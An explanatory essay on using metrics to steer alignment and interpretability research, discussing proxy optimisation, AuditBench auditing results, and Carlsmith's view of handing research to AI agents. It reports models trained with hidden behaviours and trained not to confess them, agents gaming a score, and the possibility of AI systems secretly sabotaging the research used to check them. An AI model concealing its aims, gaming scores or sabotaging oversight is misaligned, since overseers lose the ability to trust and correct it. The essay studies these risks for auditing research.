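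Marks answered that researchers can show an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can solve, as atomic physicists did in 1945. He accepted that a conceptual revolution could change which problems matter. But that would be an objection to choosing any concrete problem in advance, with or without a metric. Ngo replied that the bigger an advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve.

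Marks and Ngo both believe that bad metrics are worse than none, because they lead researchers astray. Marks isn't arguing for metrics in general, but he thinks the success rate of auditing agents could be a good one if researchers develop it properly. Ngo expects any proxy researchers can specify now to be bad, because of the nature of the alignment problem. He doesn't say what is wrong with this particular metric, though, so they never discuss whether it is a bad one, which is the question that would settle their disagreement.

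Astronomy's history offers some support to each side. In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a theory that replaced Newton's basic concepts, but astronomers had been able to state the problem without the new ones. Copernicus's sun-centred system, however, was at first not clearly more accurate than the earth-centred one, so a patron who funded only the most accurate predictions might have dropped it.

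### Metrics that depend on latents

Ngo's objection applies most directly to SAE metrics. L0, absorption tests and consistency scores all depend on latents. If someone discovered that a model's real units are curves, or components of its weights, their method might have no latents to count, so the discovery wouldn't show up as an improvement in any of these scores. A more faithful SAE could also score worse, as the four compass latents for the days of the week did on the sparsity penalty. A field that rewarded only these scores would keep improving latents even if latents were the wrong unit.

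RAVEL depends less on the choice of unit, because any method that can edit a model's belief about Paris could in principle be tested with it. The success rate of auditing agents depends on that choice even less. Sheshadri and colleagues used this rate to compare SAEs with steering, verbal descriptions of activations, and ordinary prompting.

But their metric also relies on an assumption, that a flaw is a distinct behaviour someone can describe briefly, because the agent makes ten predictions and succeeds if one of them matches the planted behaviour. If the danger in future models came from many slight tendencies acting together, researchers could raise this success rate for years without getting better at finding that danger.

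A team can write down in advance which discovery would make its metric obsolete. For a metric defined over latents, the discovery could be that another unit consistently predicts the effects of interventions better than latents do. If that happened, the team should replace the metric, since adjusting its details wouldn't help.

### What happens to the things nobody measures

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when pursuing a fixed proxy does harm. In his model, the true value of a situation depends on several features, the proxy covers only some of them, and resources are limited. He builds on Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's 2020 theorem that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature outside the proxy is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimiser could raise the proxy further by taking resources from one of those features.

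Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, which can't be negative. The true value is x + y, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Neth's features are happiness and beauty, but x could equally be the measured performance of auditing tools and y the unmeasured understanding of how models work. A field that maximises x alone ends up with about 4.25 of x and none of y, for a total value of about 4.25. This lowers the total from 6 if the field started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each. The best division, about 3.32 of each, has a total value of 6.64.

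Whether a single metric does harm therefore depends partly on how much unmeasured progress a field is already making. Marks thinks alignment researchers can't tell whether their work is succeeding, which makes even a crude metric attractive. Ngo thinks the field should mainly produce understanding, so he sees more to lose in steering by a metric. In the example, a balanced approach is much better than maximising x, whichever starting point is used.

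The theorem describes where optimisation ends up but not how quickly it gets there, so a metric could be useful for years before that point. In the example, tools and understanding also compete for the same resources, but in practice a better understanding of models may lead to better tools.

### How well the test models represent the danger

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, found Marks's proposal reasonable but worried most that the test models would differ from the most dangerous cases. Current models are bad at keeping their aims secret, so an auditor can often expose those aims by trying many prompts. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the models he worries about most. He also pointed out that a tool might help an AI agent a lot by saving it effort, but help a human auditor only slightly, because the human could work harder instead.

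The results from AuditBench fit his first concern. Sheshadri and colleagues, who include Marks, gave models hidden behaviours by training them either on documents that describe the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An agent that could only chat with the models found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used another AI model to write many different openings for the target model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0% without looking inside the target model.

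Most of that gain came from the models trained on documents. The best tool reached 86.6% on those with the weaker training against confession. On the models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and none did more than 2.1 percentage points better. With 224 runs per tool, the standard error of such a difference is up to about 4 points, so none of the tools clearly helped. A field would therefore see great progress or almost none, depending on whether it steered by the first group or the second. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model whose flaw arose naturally.

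An average can also hide useful tools. When the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. But it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the agent that could only chat. On a model preoccupied with animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37 with the summaries. A lead who kept only tools that raise the average would discard the summaries, even though they help find excessive deference, which the chat-only agent often misses.

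Fabien Roger, who also replied to Marks, thinks building good test models is the hardest and most important part of the work. He expects most auditing methods to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given test model. He therefore places the most value on test models that defeat every existing method and on tools that succeed on those models. He cares much less about raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. Marks agreed about the test models but gave more weight to gradual gains. He added that agents let a single researcher repeat a test several times during a project.

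Some of the AuditBench results look like the all-or-nothing pattern that Roger expected. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent that could only chat discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. Three other tools raised the figure to 14 or 15. SAEs raised it to 8, so they helped, but other tools helped more. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one.

AuditBench meets Marks's request for more test models and partly meets his request to separate development from testing. It doesn't meet his condition about natural flaws, since the researchers planted all 14 behaviours. Its main results also come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

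### Making room for exploration

A field can also use objective tests without ranking every project on the same score. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that most projects should have a proxy task, but makes an exception for exploratory work. Researchers choose a setting that is likely to matter, such as a capable reasoning model, and follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. Every few days, they ask whether they have found anything interesting. At the end, they have to show that their insight helps with some objective task, even one as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. If they can't, they may extend the period once.

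This partly answers Ngo, because researchers with a new ontology can choose a test that suits it. But passing a test chosen afterwards is weaker evidence, because someone who tries enough tests will probably pass one by chance. So the researchers should confirm the result with a new prediction.

Other researchers want more freedom than this. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, arguing that this would make it much easier to find out what is really going on in a model. It cites progress in finding simpler and more faithful *circuits*, the parts of a network that together carry out a computation. *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a reply to the DeepMind team at a research workshop, compares the field's situation to the upheaval in 17th-century Venetian glassmaking.

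A further objection is that understanding a model and improving a metric are different kinds of success. If researchers who study a model's internals have to beat simple prompting on every task, whether a project continues will depend on its beating prompting rather than on what anyone learned from it.

DeepMind's team accepts that the most important discoveries may come from undirected research and that part of the field should do it. But it thinks too many interpretability researchers already work this way, because they enjoy it. Two weeks is very short for developing a new ontology, so a two-week limit works better as a date for reviewing the project than as a deadline for results. The team allows more time where experiments take longer.

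### Which research to hand to AI agents

The balance between metrics and judgement matters more once AI agents do much of the research. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | A clear quantitative score | Lowering a model's rate of reward hacking |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics | Testing how a model's behaviour generalises from its training |
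| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing, with no test available when people need the answer | Identifying a new way in which AI could become dangerous |

Agents can already make quick progress on research where the goal is to raise a score, as the weak-to-strong experiment showed, though in that experiment they also found ways to game the score. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about handing normal science over to agents, and worries most about conceptual research, where human experts often disagree for a long time.

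Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme needs 40 months of number-go-up work, 40 of normal science and 20 of conceptual research, done one after another. Agents make number-go-up work 20 times as fast and normal science five times as fast, but don't help with conceptual research. The programme now takes 30 months (2 + 8 + 20), and conceptual research has grown from a fifth of the time to two-thirds. Making the agents even faster at number-go-up work would save at most two more months.

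A lead in this position may be tempted to replace conceptual work with work that can be scored. Carlsmith suggests using agents for empirical research first, and having them improve how people evaluate everything else. For example, agents could test whether people judge difficult arguments better when two AI models debate them. They could also study how an AI system behaves on tasks people can check, which provides evidence about how far to trust it on tasks they can't.

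Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this could produce AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts, without first needing major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Those systems could then help with the conceptual work. The plan becomes much riskier if the systems are secretly working against their developers, because they could sabotage the research that people use to check them. If Ngo is right that alignment mainly needs new ontologies, people may need to make conceptual advances earlier than Carlsmith hopes.

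### Who keeps a metric up to date

Marks's condition is that test models keep changing, and someone has to do that work. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks in industry and academia, held between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one of them regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that AI companies would soon train on any question he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

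Benchmarks go out of date, but updating one takes time and money and brings little reward. One developer had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he couldn't find out whether anyone was using it. Those who worked in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks to make decisions about their own products. They relied on internal tests, which they constantly adapted using records of real use and feedback from users.

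Five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common this is. But their accounts explain how a metric can stay in use after it stops being informative. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body could collect information about who uses each benchmark, and that developers should agree on when to retire one. They also want companies to describe their internal tests publicly, since outsiders can rarely examine them.

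Marks estimated that the first high-quality test model for auditing took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and he thought he could build a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, ten new models a year would need 15 to 30 months of work, or roughly one to three full-time researchers. A funder who wants a field to steer by this metric should pay for that work separately, because a researcher who is rewarded only for raising the score has no reason to make the test harder.

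### The choices for a funder or team lead

**A single metric** suits a narrow job where people will soon see whether the result works, such as making an established auditing tool faster. Researchers get quick feedback, and a newcomer with a good result can overrule a famous sceptic. But everyone also has a reason to neglect whatever the metric leaves out.

**Using several metrics** makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one test, and it can reveal tools that work on different flaws. This is a good choice when researchers know the main ways a method could fail. Neth warns that a set of proxies can still omit something that nobody knows how to measure. Someone also has to decide what to do when the metrics disagree, and averaging them produces a single metric again.

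Expert judgement is the best available guide when a project might change how people describe the problem. An expert can recognise that latents are the wrong unit, even if every score based on them is rising. But experts have favourite methods and limited time, and their disagreements can last for years. A funder can reduce these problems by asking several experts to write down their predictions separately before the results arrive.

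**A mixture** lets the weight of the metric vary between projects. Suppose a metric and a panel of experts each estimate a project's value, with independent errors that average out to zero. If the typical errors (standard deviations) are σₘ for the metric and σₑ for the experts, the most accurate combination gives the metric a weight of

σₑ² / (σₘ² + σₑ²)

and gives the rest to the experts. For an ordinary auditing tool, the metric's error might be 1 and the experts' error 2, so the metric gets 80% of the weight. For a project that proposes a new unit of analysis, the metric's error might be 4, and its weight falls to 20%. If the experts base their opinions on the same metric, the errors aren't independent and the formula gives false confidence.

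A lead can estimate these errors by keeping old scores and expert predictions and comparing them with the results of later, more thorough tests. Until that record exists, it seems sensible to use the metric to choose between versions of a tool, and to rely on expert judgment to choose which problems to work on. The lead can also reserve part of the budget for exploration and another part for people who build test models designed to defeat the current tools.

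Neth also considers pursuing a proxy only until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires a team to notice that the true value is falling, possibly only after a delay, and to work out whether the optimisation caused it. The lead should therefore decide in advance who can suspend the metric, and choose someone whose project doesn't depend on the score.
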